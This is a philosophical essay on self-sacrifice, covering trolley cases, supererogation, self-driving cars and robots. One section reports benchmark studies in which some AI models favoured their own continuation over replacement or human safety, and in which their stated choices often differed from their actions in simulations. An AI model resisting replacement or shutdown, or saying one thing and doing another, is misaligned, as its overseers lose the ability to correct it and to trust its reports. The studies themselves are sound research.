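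The court held that passengers do not consent to being shot down by boarding a plane, and that they keep their full protection even if they may have only minutes to live. It added that people on the ground can rarely be sure what is happening on board. In its view, the state must protect the people in the target building, but only by means that respect the rights of those on the plane. The court saw no violation of dignity in shooting down a plane that carried only the attackers, since they had created the danger and could end it by giving up.

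The language of objects recalls Kant's rule against using people merely as means, but shooting down the plane would not use the passengers as the surgeon uses his victim, because it would work just as well if their seats were empty. They are closer to the patient in the gas case, except that they will probably die anyway. Foot thought this made it reasonable to kill the man stuck in the cave, so the court's position is stricter than hers. It rests on the idea that a state may not authorize in advance killing some innocent people to save others, even when more people will die as a result. The judges did not decide how the criminal law should treat a minister or pilot who shot the plane down anyway.

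## Sacrificing oneself to save others

A person who saves others by giving up his own life chooses the sacrifice himself, unlike the man on the side track in Switch or the passengers whom the German court protected. When Urmson's soldier throws himself on a grenade, the men around him survive and none of them can complain about how he saved them. But if jumping was the best thing he could do, it is hard to see why he had no duty to do it.

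### How the best act can be optional

Urmson began with what other people may say about a hero. On his view, as Pybus summarises it in *'Saints and Heroes'* (1982) before attacking it, a soldier may feel that he has to jump on a grenade, but nobody could tell his comrades afterwards that they should have done so. Nobody could reproach a doctor for not volunteering in a plague-ridden city either. Urmson thought of duty as the minimum that people need from one another to live together, which they can demand like a debt. He thought ideals went beyond that minimum, so people can admire them without demanding them.

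Supererogation, or doing good beyond what duty requires, faces a difficulty that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the "good-ought tie-up". If an act is good, there are reasons to do it. If it is the best act available, those reasons outweigh the reasons for doing anything else, and a person who ignores them seems to be at fault. If so, the best available act is never optional. One reply is that "ought" has a weaker and a stronger use. "You ought to see the Caravaggio exhibition" is a recommendation, while "you ought to attend the next faculty meeting" may be binding. Perhaps people ought to do the best act only in the weaker sense. But a defender of supererogation still has to explain why the recommendation doesn't become a duty.

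The philosopher Samuel Scheffler explained why such sacrifice is optional by pointing to what the agent would lose. He proposed that each person has a *prerogative* to give his own interests more weight, within limits, than an impartial observer would. If a soldier may count his own life as ten lives, he need not jump on a grenade to save five men. He may still choose to, because the prerogative permits him to favour himself but doesn't require it. If the grenade threatened twelve men, jumping would become his duty. Nobody knows the right multiplier, and a follower of Urmson might deny that any number of lives turns heroism into an obligation.

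John Rawls similarly described supererogatory acts as ones that would normally be duties if they did not involve loss or risk to the agent. That description does not fit every act people call supererogatory. Forgiving someone may involve almost no loss or risk and still seem optional, and some philosophers think forgiveness is valuable partly because we are free to withhold it. Urmson regretted in 1988 that a single term had come to cover saints and heroes along with people who are merely considerate. In the soldier's case, at least, the obvious reason nobody can demand that he jump is that he stands to lose his life.

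Classical utilitarians don't recognize acts that go beyond duty. They hold that a soldier who can save five comrades by throwing himself on a grenade has a duty to do so, and that he does wrong if he hesitates until it explodes. Some consequentialists soften this by requiring only an outcome that is good enough. But that excuses too much, since someone who could save five people as easily as three would be free to save only three. Kant, by contrast, suspected some heroes of vanity and thought that they might be violating duties to themselves.

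Pybus denies that any act is supererogatory. She argues that anyone who sincerely praises the soldier on moral grounds is saying that people ought to be like him, and that it is confused to call something a moral ideal while feeling no obligation to pursue it. She does not think everyone should jump on grenades, since it would be pointless if they all did. In her view, people are praising the soldier's courage, and everyone has a duty to be as brave as morality requires. For an agoraphobic person, that may mean doing an elderly neighbour's shopping. This is a good argument against people who admire heroes and ask nothing of themselves, but it does not settle whether a particular soldier must jump on a grenade, because Pybus accepts that courage need not involve dying for others.

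Smilansky (2021), in *A Puzzle about Self-Sacrificing Altruism*, questions whether the hero's act is even the best one. He considers a woman who dies to save a single stranger. Her sacrifice makes her an exceptionally admirable person, so the world loses someone better than the person she saves. Smilansky infers that such sacrifices may often be mistakes. He adds that someone who has already risked her life for a drowning child should be especially careful not to do it again, though he admits that this sounds absurd. His argument works only if the worth of people's lives depends on their merit, and a rescuer who believed that would have to find out who was drowning before deciding whether to help. He makes the argument only for rescues of one person, so it gives the soldier little reason not to sacrifice himself.

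### The all-or-nothing problem

If people are excused from helping at great sacrifice to themselves, strange results follow when they can help in more than one way. The philosopher Joe Horton described a case that Pummer (2019), in *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing*, calls Armsgiving. Two children face a deadly threat, and a passer-by who sacrifices his arms can save either one of them or both.

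| Option | Cost to the rescuer | Children saved | Plausible verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | None | 0 | Permissible |
| Save one | Both arms | 1 | Wrong |
| Save both | Both arms | 2 | Permissible and admirable |

Losing both arms is a large enough sacrifice that a rescuer may permissibly do nothing. But he loses them whether he saves one child or two, so the loss cannot justify leaving the second child to die. Horton imagines a rescuer who dislikes one of the children and is willing to save only the other. If doing nothing is permissible and saving only one is wrong, it seems this man ought to do nothing. A child he was willing to save would then die so that he could avoid acting wrongly, which cannot be right.

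On Horton's solution, what the rescuer ought to do depends on what he is willing to give up. He may do nothing if he is unwilling to lose his arms. But if he would lose them to save one child, the loss no longer justifies failing to save both, so he ought to save both. If he refuses, he ought at least to save one.

Pummer finds two difficulties with Horton's view. Anyone who makes a sacrifice was willing to make it, so the view implies that it was their duty and that nobody has ever performed a supererogatory rescue. The view also requires more of generous people than of mean ones. Suppose two men both keep their arms, but one was torn and remained willing to give them up, while the other never considered it. On Horton's view, only the first man has done wrong.

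Pummer instead rejects the step from "doing nothing is permissible and saving one is wrong" to "do nothing rather than save one". Similar reasoning works in some cases. If a person may say something nice or say nothing, but may not say something nasty, he ought to keep quiet when he isn't going to be nice. But the reasoning fails when the wrong act does far more good than the permissible one. In Pummer's extreme example, a woman can save a hundred children by pressing a button that will also drop her into a pit of red-hot coals. A second button would do the same and also save another child's foot. Pressing the first button is wrong, since nothing justifies leaving the child to lose a foot. But it would be absurd to tell her that she must let the hundred die if she will not press the second button. Pummer says she has a *conditional permission* to do the next best thing, given that she will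 not do the best.

His solution is more convincing, although it implies that a wrong act can be morally better than a permissible one. In Armsgiving, saving one child is wrong only because the rescuer has no excuse for leaving the other. If the second child had been out of reach, saving the first would have been heroic.

The reasoning also applies to everyday choices such as charitable giving. In *Effective altruism for everyone*, Horton and Pummer (2017) argue that anyone who is going to give to charity ought to choose the one that will do the most good with the gift. They rely on the principle that it is wrong to make a sacrifice for a smaller good when the same sacrifice would achieve a greater one. They acknowledge that this principle is controversial and also offer a weaker version.

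### Thomson's three-option case

Thomson used self-sacrifice to argue that the common view of Switch is mistaken. In "Turning the Trolley" (2008), she gave the bystander a third option. He can do nothing and let five people die, turn the trolley to the right and kill a workman, or turn it to the left and kill himself. Shaver (2011), in *Thomson's Trolley Switch*, separates her argument about people who would not have died for the five from her argument about people who would. Together they run as follows:

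1. If the bystander can turn the trolley onto himself, he may not turn it onto the workman.
2. He has no duty to turn it onto himself, because dying for five strangers is supererogatory.
3. So he may let the five die.
4. In Switch he cannot turn the trolley onto himself. But if he would not have paid for the rescue with his own life, he may not make somebody else pay.
5. Very few people would have paid.
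6. Those few cannot assume that the workman is equally generous, so they may not kill him without his consent.
7. So nobody may turn the trolley in Switch.

If Thomson is right, Switch has the same answer as Footbridge, and the principle that killing is worse than letting die can explain both. Her conclusion applies only to bystanders. A trolley driver who stays on course kills the five rather than letting them die, so she thought he must turn the trolley onto the one man, even if he would not have turned it onto himself.

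Thomson did not admire the few people in step 6. She could understand someone dying for his children, his friends or a cause. But she thought that being willing to die merely on learning that five strangers would live was "a sign of a serious moral defect". She compared such a person to a man who hears that five strangers need organs and immediately offers all of his. She wrote that no reputable surgeon would perform the operation. Her criticism does not apply to Urmson's soldier if the men around him are his friends.

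### Imposing a cost one would not pay

Shaver mainly objects to step 4. He imagines a man who would not accept even a blackened toenail to save five people. That man can hardly feel entitled to blacken someone else's toenail, but he ought to do it if the five will otherwise die. Similarly, a president who avoided the draft when young may be in no position to send others to war, but whether to introduce a draft still depends on military need and the loss of liberty. In both examples, a person lacks the standing to impose a sacrifice on others but may be right to impose it. The bystander's unwillingness to die for the five may therefore reflect badly on him without making it wrong to turn the trolley.

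Thomson could answer that everyone owes five people a toenail but nobody owes them his life. Kamm illustrates this distinction with a spare life preserver, which its owner ought to throw to drowning people even if he does not want to. The revised principle would then be that a person may impose a loss on someone else only if he would have had a duty to bear it himself. Shaver doubts this too, partly because people are more confident that the bystander may turn the trolley than that the principle is true. A prerogative like Scheffler's does not support the principle either, because it explains why the bystander may give extra weight to his own life but not why he must give extra weight to the workman's.

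Kamm also offers counterexamples. A man who needs his life preserver to survive may keep it, even if five others will drown. If he does not need it, he may throw it to the five and let a sixth person drown, although that person had no duty to die for them either. Thomson could reply that this is letting die, which is less serious than killing. In a case closer to killing, a passer-by puts a shield around the five, knowing that the trolley will bounce off it and kill someone else. Kamm thinks he may do so even if he would not have put up the shield if the trolley were going to bounce towards him. In her view, he must accept that somebody else may impose the same loss on him.

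The appeal to consent in step 6 is no stronger. Di Nucci, in *Self-Sacrifice and the Trolley Problem*, objects that the question was always whether the bystander may turn the trolley *without* consent. Shaver adds that if the workman's lack of consent alone made turning it wrong, Thomson would not have needed the three-option case. She needs a reason to think killing him is worse than letting five people die. The general principle about killing and letting die would supply one, but Switch was the main reason to doubt it.

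### From three options to two

Even if Thomson is right about the three-option case, it may not follow that she is right about Switch. Kamm points out that adding an option can make another option wrong. For example, a person may kill a murderer if that is the only way to stop the murder, but not if shooting him in the leg would be enough.

As she notes, this example is not quite parallel, because the person ought to take the extra option, while the bystander may decline to kill himself. Armsgiving is closer. The passer-by may decline to save both children, but because he could save both, it is wrong to save only one. In the same way, the bystander's chance to die instead might make it wrong to kill the workman, and in Switch he has no such chance. Kamm suggests this could be because someone choosing between himself and another person may have to treat the two alike, a demand that does not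 arise when his own life is not at stake.

She does not think that the bystander must treat them alike, and neither she nor Shaver accepts step 1. Shaver ranks turning the trolley onto oneself first, turning it onto the workman second and doing nothing last. A bystander too frightened to die would then show poor character by killing the workman instead, but worse character by letting five people die. This resembles Pummer's advice to do the next best thing, except that saving one child harms nobody, whereas Shaver's second-best option kills a man. His ranking assumes that killing one person is better than letting five die, which a deontologist like Thomson denies.

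The philosopher William FitzPatrick questioned the support for step 1 in a different way. According to Shaver, he argued that people's views about imposing sacrifices on others come mostly from cases that do not involve diverting a threat. If Thomson was relying on respect for the workman as a moral equal, some ways of understanding respect allow turning the trolley. Shaver defends her on this point because she appealed only to her readers' agreement about the three-option case.

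Thomson rejected using a coin toss to decide whether the bystander or the workman dies, although it might seem fairer than either man's certain death. She argued that the bystander would be imposing a 50% risk of death on someone for a rescue he had no duty to attempt.

### What people say they would do

Thomson's readers may disagree with her about the three-option case. Bryce Huebner and Marc Hauser (2011) put it to people online, and Di Nucci reports their results. When the bystander was named Jesse, 43% said that Jesse should kill the one person, 38% that Jesse should die and about 19% that Jesse should do nothing. When the bystander was "you", the figures were 48%, 34% and 18%. Huebner and Hauser concluded that Thomson's view was far from common opinion, because more than four-fifths still wanted to save the five. The results do not show that people think self-sacrifice is a duty, even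 though many chose it, since "should" may only express a recommendation.

Di Nucci thought they had asked the wrong question, because Thomson aimed to change people's minds about *Switch*. In December 2011 he surveyed 152 people online. Some answered the three-option case before *Switch*, some answered *Switch* first, and the rest began with a version with a stranger on each side track.

| What people answered first | Number of people | Would turn the trolley in Switch |
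|---|---|---|
| Three options, including self-sacrifice | 75 | 38.7% |
| Switch itself | 45 | 66.7% |
| Three options, without self-sacrifice | 32 | 56.3% |

Chance alone would rarely produce the difference of 28 percentage points between the first two groups, and Di Nucci takes it to support Thomson's prediction. But only the third group could show whether self-sacrifice made the difference, and its result falls between the other two and, as Di Nucci acknowledges, does not differ significantly from either. The groups are also more unequal in size than an even three-way split would usually produce, so more people may have dropped out of some versions than others.

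The order of the questions may explain the result. Of the 74 people in the first group who answered the three-option case, half chose to do nothing, compared with 18% in Huebner and Hauser's study. Another 26 chose to kill the one person. When the group then answered Switch, 29 chose to turn the trolley, so many may have repeated their first answer. Other researchers have found similar order effects, and Di Nucci accepts that his survey may show only that opinions about Switch are unstable. Even this instability would weaken arguments that treat the common judgement about Switch as settled.

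In *The Role of Self-Sacrifice in Moral Dilemmas* (2015), Sachdeva, Iliev and colleagues asked 122 students in India and the United States to rate jumping off the footbridge and pushing somebody else off it, from 1 (complete disapproval) to 6 (complete approval). Jumping scored 3.78 on average and pushing 3.31. In cases like Switch, where the harm is indirect, ratings did not differ significantly between sacrificing oneself (3.87) and sacrificing someone else (3.98). So people disapproved of direct harm more than indirect harm only when somebody else suffered it.

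In their second study, 422 students, most of them Iranian, rated sacrifices on a scale from −3 to 3. Sacrificing oneself averaged 0.82, sacrificing a stranger −0.14 and sacrificing a close relative −0.67. If people admired self-sacrifice simply because the agent loses a great deal, sacrificing a relative should have scored well too. A father who gives up his son suffers a terrible loss, but the life he sacrifices is not his own.

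These ratings measure approval, so they cannot show whether people regard jumping as a duty or as more than duty requires. Sachdeva and colleagues also caution that the cases were hypothetical and that context matters. They suggest that most people would admire a soldier who jumped on a grenade but would find it aberrant if he gave away all his organs to save his comrades. Thomson reacted in much the same way to the organ donor in her example.

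### Why the decider and the onlooker give different answers

The third study by Sachdeva and colleagues varied the viewpoint from which 186 online participants saw the footbridge. Those who saw it through the eyes of the person acting rated jumping 4.44 out of 6 on average and pushing 3.47. Those who watched from outside showed no such preference.

Real heroes and their admirers also disagree. People who have risked their lives for others often say they only did what they had to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says they would probably answer no if asked whether everyone else should have done the same, and regards this as an inconsistency typical of modest people. Peter Winch might have said that the heroes had found out something about themselves.

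The two answers may also be compatible, because the soldier is deciding what to do with his own life, while an onlooker is deciding what can be demanded of him. The soldier can give up his prerogative to protect his life, but a sergeant who ordered him to jump would be giving it up for him. An onlooker can therefore believe that jumping is the best thing the soldier could do and still have no right to demand it.

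Simkulet (2013) argues in *Trolley Cases and Autonomy Violation* that consent explains why pushing the man off the footbridge is wrong. He can decide for himself whether to jump, and pushing him takes that decision away. In Simkulet's version of Switch, the workers wear ear protection and nobody can consult them, so the decision is left to the bystander. This accounts for the difference between the two cases, but being unable to ask the workman who would be killed is no evidence that he would agree, and he would probably refuse.

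Even a volunteer may not be free to give up his life if he has obligations to others. Smilansky excludes from his examples a single parent of five young children, because her death would harm people to whom she has major obligations. Such obligations could also turn a self-sacrifice case into a genuine dilemma. The soldier does not face a dilemma if jumping is supererogatory, because he then has no duty to jump. But according to Kamm, Thomson thought that a driver who can turn a trolley onto himself has a duty to do so rather than kill five people. If the driver is also the only parent of small children, he has a conflicting duty to them to stay alive. His duty not to kill the five probably overrides it, but it is less clear which duty is stronger if only one person is on the track.

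## What self-sacrifice means when a machine decides

A driver who turns a trolley onto himself is deciding about his own life. When software makes the decision, "self-sacrifice" can mean three things. A warehouse robot that rolls under a falling shelf to protect a worker sacrifices itself. A self-driving car that steers into a wall to spare pedestrians sacrifices its passenger. A chatbot that tells a healthy user to donate a kidney to a stranger sacrifices nothing, and the user bears the loss if she follows the advice.

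| What the machine does | Who bears the loss | Whose consent matters |
|---|---|---|
| Gives up itself | Its owner, the people who rely on it and perhaps the machine | The owner's and perhaps the machine's |
| Gives up the person it serves | The passenger | The passenger's |
| Advises a sacrifice | The person who follows the advice | That person's |

### A robot on the third track

Suppose a maintenance robot controls the switch in Thomson's three-option case. It can let the trolley kill five people, send it onto a workman, or send it onto the track where the robot itself stands. Thomson held that a human bystander may decline to die, because nobody has a duty to die for five strangers. This permission depends on what the bystander would lose. If nothing can be good or bad for the robot, it has no life of its own to favour, so its designers ought to build it to send the trolley onto its own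 track.

The owner still loses a robot. Like the owner of Kamm's spare life preserver, he ought to give it up even if he would rather keep it. A system without interests uses up its owner's property in a rescue, as an airbag does, so it can't sacrifice itself the way Urmson's soldier does.

If the workman's track is the only alternative, the designer also can't justify killing him by saying that the robot would have gone under the trolley itself. The robot automatically passes Thomson's test, that nobody may impose a death he would not have accepted himself, but only because its own existence has no value to it.

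### Copies, backups and moral standing

If the robot's software also runs elsewhere, the trolley destroys only the robot's body and whatever it has recorded since its last backup. For a care robot, that could include a change a doctor made that morning to a patient's medicine, which matters to the patient. A machine that controls a hospital's ventilators should treat its own destruction as a serious loss, because patients could die as a result. It can therefore make sense to instruct a machine to protect itself even if it has no interests.

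The answer changes if the machine may have *moral standing*, meaning that its interests count for its own sake. It then depends largely on what a backup preserves. If the restored robot is the same individual, it has lost a day's memories, which most people would think anyone ought to give up to save five lives. If each running copy is a separate individual, a backup helps the robot on the track no more than a twin brother would help a man standing there. The robot would then have as good a claim as the bystander to decline. A rule that always sent it under the trolley would take that choice away from it, which a sergeant may not do to a soldier.

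Designers could train the robot to be willing to sacrifice itself, but consent is suspect when the people who benefit from it produced it. We would distrust a servant's willingness to die for a household that had raised him from birth to do so. One could reply that parents also shape what their children will die for, and that nobody wrongs a robot by letting it do what it most wants. This reply has some force, since there was no earlier robot whose wishes the training overrode, but it fails if the training changed only what the robot says and not what it wants.

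Copies also make it hard to count lives. Parfit argued that losses to different people add up. If every running copy counts as much as a person, somebody could start a thousand copies on one server and ask the fire brigade to save the server before the man in the next room. Anyone who counts copies this way must accept that request or explain why a thousand nearly identical lives count for less than a thousand different ones.

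### Asimov's laws and how to exploit them

The best-known rule for a machine's self-sacrifice comes from fiction. Isaac Asimov gave the robots in his stories three laws, which Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, sets out roughly as follows:

1. A robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, allow one to come to harm.
2. It must follow human orders, except those that would break the first law.
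3. It must preserve itself, provided that this breaks neither of the other two laws.

A higher law always overrides a lower one, so a robot must accept its own destruction if this keeps a human from harm or if a human orders it. The laws settle the three-option case, because the robot can save everyone by sacrificing itself. They don't settle Switch, because turning the trolley injures the workman, doing nothing lets five people come to harm, and the first law forbids both. Ranking the laws only resolves conflicts between them, and this conflict is within the first law.

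The ranking is also easy to exploit. Because obedience comes before survival, anyone could destroy a robot by ordering it to walk into a canal. Designers could prevent this by limiting whose orders count, but threats are harder to deal with. Suppose a robot is guarding ten people, and an attacker says he will shoot a hostage unless it destroys itself. The first law forbids the robot to let the hostage come to harm and overrides the third, which tells it to protect itself. The robot therefore destroys itself, and the attacker can now reach the ten. If the robot foresees this and refuses, it lets the hostage die, which the first law also forbids. An attacker with no hostage could get the same result with a convincing lie, which would work on every robot with the same program.

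Foot's reason for refusing the blackmailing tyrant is that the duty not to injure is stricter than the duty to aid. This doesn't help the robot, because the attacker isn't asking it to injure anyone. A human guard could at least appeal to his right to stay alive. Designers could instead make every robot ignore attackers who demand its destruction, and announce this so that attackers have less reason to make such threats. But an attacker who didn't believe the announcement might still kill the hostage, and her family could complain that the designers had let her die to keep a machine running.

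Nallur describes how Vanderelst and Winfield implemented the three laws in a humanoid robot. Every few seconds, a component called a consequence engine predicted the results of the robot's plans. It penalized violations of the first law most and violations of the third least, and interrupted plans that would lead to a violation. Nallur considers this design extremely fragile because a single typing error in the code could reverse the robot's priorities.

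*SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) includes a rule, amended automatically by software, that puts human safety above a robot's own existence, except where doing so would permanently end the robot's ability to protect human life. The exception would help the robot guarding ten people, but it could also excuse almost any robot without a backup from ever sacrificing itself, since a destroyed robot can't protect anyone.

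### What current models choose

Researchers have begun to measure how AI models rank their own continuation against human safety. Herrador (2025), in *The PacifAIst Benchmark*, gave eight language models 700 written scenarios, each with four possible answers. In one scenario, the model manages a factory where an explosion will severely injure workers unless the model sends a power surge through its own servers, which would destroy it. Other scenarios concern scarce resources or honesty towards supervisors. GPT-5 chose the answer that put people first least often, 79.49% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it most often, 90.31% of the time. In the scenarios about the model's own survival, Claude Sonnet 4 and Mistral Medium 3 both scored 73.81%.

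In the remaining 26% of cases, these two models may have refused to decide or deferred to a human rather than saved themselves, since all three count against a model. The scoring is also sometimes debatable. In one scenario, an enemy bomber will hit a factory that houses the model's backup server unless the model shoots it down, in which case it will crash into a school and kill the same number of people. Herrador counts shooting the bomber down as correct because that choice can't be self-serving. But a model that lets the bomber go may simply be reluctant to kill, as many deontologists would be.

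Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, used a less direct method. They gave 23 models the same comparison between two AI systems twice. Each model played first the system in use and then its proposed replacement, which was slightly better on average. A model showed bias if it favoured whichever system it was playing. Thirteen of the 23 models did this in more than 40% of 1,000 scenarios, and rates ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4. A low rate is not always a good sign, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 also accepted replacement by models with weaker published results.

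The main scenarios put no human in danger, so they show a bias towards an assigned role, not a willingness to let people die. But they do bear on the question of copies. When Migliarini and colleagues described the replacement as a fine-tuned version of the old system, the bias fell by 8.7 percentage points in one version of the model Qwen3 and by 16.5 in another. The models may have treated such a successor as partial survival, or they may have been repeating the way people write about upgrades.

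A model may not do what it chooses in a written test. In *ConflictBench*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) used Herrador's scenarios to build 150 simulations in which a model acts over several turns. The eight models they tested put people first in 85% to 93% of the single questions but in only 46% to 76% of the simulations. Most of the failures came in scenarios about resources and deception. When people were in immediate danger and the model's own survival was at stake, the models put people first more often, about 75% to 90% of the time.

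*SURVAIVAL* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models simulated tools and had them make decisions about themselves, such as whether to hand their work to a replacement. Across 142 scenarios, the models showed self-preservation in 26.4% of runs, from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The count includes runs in which a model protested and then complied, and only some of the scenarios involved anyone's safety. In the runs with self-preservation, the models' words matched their actions only 43% of the time. A stated choice is therefore weak evidence of how a model will act, especially when nobody is in obvious danger, though it is good evidence that the model can recognise the answer people want.

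### When a car gives up its passenger

A self-driving car about to hit five pedestrians may be able to stay on course, swerve into one person on the pavement, or swerve into a wall and kill its passenger. This resembles Thomson's three-option case, except that the person deciding there can sacrifice themselves, while whoever programs the car is choosing only among other people's lives.

Even if a passenger may refuse to die for five strangers, Parfit's reply to Taurek counts against letting the car refuse for him, since David's permission to favour his own life does not extend to a nurse. A carmaker could object that the car is more like a bodyguard, whom the passenger pays to take his side, but even a bodyguard may not kill five bystanders to protect his client. A car that stays on course kills the pedestrians, so it is closer to Thomson's trolley driver, who must turn the trolley onto himself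 if he can, than to her bystander. An owner who sends his car through a crowded street is somewhat like that driver, but a child asleep in the back seat is not.

An owner could also choose a setting in advance that would kill him to save five pedestrians. This would be real self-sacrifice because he would have consented, but he could not consent for guests in the car.

In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) ran six online surveys asking a total of 1,928 people in the United States what such cars should do. The scores in the table are medians out of 100 unless marked otherwise.

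| Study | Participants | What they considered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | Killing one passenger or ten pedestrians | 76% thought sacrificing the passenger more moral |
| 2 | 451 | Saving between 1 and 100 pedestrians | 23% approved when it saved only one, and more approved as the number rose |
| 3 | 259 | Buying a car to ride in with a family member | 50 for a car that protects passengers, 19 for one that minimises deaths |
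| 4 | 267 | A car that kills its passenger to save ten | 50 points for morality, 50 for other people's cars, 33 for buying one |
| 5 | 376 | Requiring the sacrifice by law | 70 for its morality, but average support for enforcement below 50 |
| 6 | 393 | Buying a car with or without such a law | 59 without the law, 21 with it |

People approved of cars that sacrifice their passengers and were content for others to own them, but they preferred not to buy one. The purchases were hypothetical, and participants had to imagine their own deaths just before saying what they would buy, so real buyers might be less reluctant. Bonnefon and colleagues also warn that attitudes to a new technology may change.

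### Why the choice of car is a social dilemma

In a social dilemma, each person gains by making a choice that leaves everyone worse off if they all make it. Suppose everyone in a town rides and walks equally often, and every serious crash must kill either one passenger or ten pedestrians. Count the risk of being the passenger as 1 and the risk of being among the pedestrians as 10. A buyer's total risk then depends on his own car and on everybody else's:

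| | Others' cars minimise deaths | Others' cars protect passengers |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's car minimises deaths | 1 | 11 |
| Buyer's car protects him | 0 | 10 |

Each buyer is safer in a car that protects him, whatever the others do. But if everybody buys one, each person's risk is 10, when it could have been 1.

The buyer may face a conflict between duty and self-interest, as Sidgwick described, rather than a moral dilemma. He may know that he ought to buy the car that minimises deaths and be tempted by the other one. Whoever programs the car faces a moral conflict between a duty to protect the passenger and a duty not to kill pedestrians. A law covering every car would remove the buyer's temptation, but lawmakers would still have to decide which duty comes first.

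Such a law might also lead to more deaths, as Bonnefon and colleagues point out. Suppose human drivers kill 1,000 people a year, self-driving cars would kill 100, and a rule to minimise deaths would save five of those 100. If the rule put off enough buyers to delay the new cars by one year, 900 more people would die, and the rule would take 180 years to save as many.

### Passengers, pedestrians and observers

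Kallioinen, Pershina and colleagues (2019), in *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers*, used virtual reality to put 184 people in the position of a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer. In one scene, a car had to endanger either two pedestrians or its two occupants. An estimated 99% of participants preferred that the car spare the pedestrians when this meant veering towards a parked van, but only 53% did when it meant veering towards a cliff. Passengers were less willing than pedestrians or observers to have the car veer towards the cliff.

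In their second study, 368 people watched animations online. When a human driver could save pedestrians by swerving into a train, participants who saw the scene from a pedestrian's viewpoint tended to favour swerving even if only one pedestrian was in danger, while observers favoured it only when there were four. The groups agreed more closely about self-driving cars.

Mayer, Bell and Buchner (2021), in *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, found that people's preferences about self-driving cars also depended on the role they imagined themselves in. In the first experiment, 325 people imagined being a pedestrian, the passenger or an observer, and saw sketches of a car that would kill either its passenger or one, two, five or ten pedestrians. At every number, those in the pedestrian role were the most willing to sacrifice the passenger,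 and those in the passenger role were the least willing. Pedestrians and observers no longer differed significantly once five lives were at stake. Across the experiments, a majority in every role preferred to save several other people rather than themselves. A further experiment found no sign that people said this only to look good.

*Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* reports seven studies in which people favoured the party whose perspective they took. Asking them to judge as observers did not necessarily remove this bias. In the virtual reality study, observers were also among the least confident when weighing children's lives against the lives of a larger number of adults.

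The experimenters assigned the participants their roles, and no participant was in danger. The studies therefore show how easily a standpoint influences a judgement, but not that each standpoint rationally supports a different answer. Real passengers and pedestrians would have stronger reasons to disagree, though the studies suggest that many would still accept a rule that sacrificed one person to save several.

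### Germany's rules

In 2017, an ethics commission of Germany's transport ministry published guidelines for self-driving cars. As Kallioinen and colleagues report, rule 8 opposes a standard procedure for deciding dilemmas. Rule 9 prohibits distinguishing between potential victims by age, gender, or physical or mental condition. Under the same rule, people who help create the risks of traffic "must not sacrifice non-involved parties".

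Rule 8 is difficult to follow, because a car's software will do something in a dilemma whether or not anyone has planned for it. Rule 9 seems to favour pedestrians over passengers, but that depends on who counts as involved. Mayer and colleagues take pedestrians in general to be protected, while Kallioinen and colleagues give the narrower example of pedestrians on a pavement. Even there, public opinion differs from the rule. In the virtual reality study, an estimated 84% thought it more acceptable to endanger people on the pavement than to endanger twice as many people on the road.

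Germany's Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2021, requires cars that drive without a human at the controls to have an accident-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority and does not weigh lives by personal characteristics. It does not specify whether a car may kill its passenger to save several pedestrians. By May 2022, German law allowed cars that can drive themselves in certain conditions, including some that never need a person to take over (Mayer, 2022, *Autonome Fahrzeuge und moralische Dilemmas*).

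A law requiring cars to sacrifice their passengers would resemble the law on hijacked planes that the Federal Constitutional Court struck down, because the state would be authorising some deaths in advance to prevent others. A defender could answer that people in a car help create the danger, while people on a hijacked plane do not, but this argument is weaker for a child in the back seat than for the car's owner.

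### Advising a person to accept a sacrifice

Suppose a human bystander controls the trolley and asks an AI system for advice. The system can tell him to do nothing, to kill the workman or to turn the trolley onto himself. If it recommends self-sacrifice, he can still refuse, so the decision about his life remains his. If it recommends killing the workman, the bystander's consent doesn't give the workman a say in whether he dies.

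The system should not hide the option of self-sacrifice, because the bystander might want to take it. But if dying for the five is supererogatory, the system would mislead him by calling it his duty. It could truthfully say that the act would save five lives and that many people would admire it. The system risks nothing, unlike a fellow soldier, who usually shares some of the risk he urges a comrade to take.

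Nallur describes an early medical program whose advice nurses were free to ignore. If a patient refused an antibiotic that could save his life, the program treated the refusal as not fully autonomous, because he might not have foreseen the consequences, and advised the nurse to try again to change his mind. Persistence is easier to defend here than in the kidney case, because the antibiotic would benefit the patient himself. A chatbot that treated every refusal to donate as a sign of poor understanding could keep pressing the user until she gave in, and her consent would then mean little.

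Even gentle encouragement has a large total effect when one system talks to many people. If 100,000 healthy users ask whether to donate a kidney, and the system's wording persuades one in a hundred, a thousand people will have an operation they would otherwise have declined. All of them may have consented, and their kidneys may save many patients. But a friend who gives the same advice knows the donor and can help her if something goes wrong. The system has less reason to be confident that the sacrifice is right for her, so it should explain the risks and benefits and leave the recommendation to people who know her.

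## Why no single principle avoids obvious harm

Each of the simple principles discussed so far goes badly wrong in at least one case, and a machine in wide use may well encounter that case. This is a problem for a designer who might try to avoid moral conflicts by having a machine follow one principle everywhere. The approach does have advantages, since people would know what to expect from the machine and a court could check whether it had done what it should.

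### The argument in four steps

1. The system has to act, because staying on course or refusing to decide also has victims.
2. For each single principle, there is a case in which following it does serious harm that anyone could see at the time and that another option would have avoided.
3. A widely used system will meet such cases.
4. So a system that follows a single principle will sometimes do serious, visible and avoidable harm.

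The argument depends mostly on the second premise. Smart defends half of it in *Utilitarianism for and against* by arguing that the demands of a deontological system cannot always coincide with human welfare, so in some possible cases it must require acts that lead to avoidable misery. The Transplant case supports the other half, since a surgeon who counts only lives will kill a healthy man for his organs.

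Examples cannot prove the premise for every principle anyone might invent. Kamm's principle gave the common answer in eight cases before she thought of the tractor case. A "principle" that listed the right answer to every possible case would also escape the premise, but nobody has such a list.

Whether the third premise holds depends on the machine. If one decision in ten million is of the dangerous kind, a system that makes a billion decisions a year will face about a hundred of them annually, while a robot vacuum cleaner may never face one. Designers can also make these cases rarer, for instance by having cars slow down near crossings.

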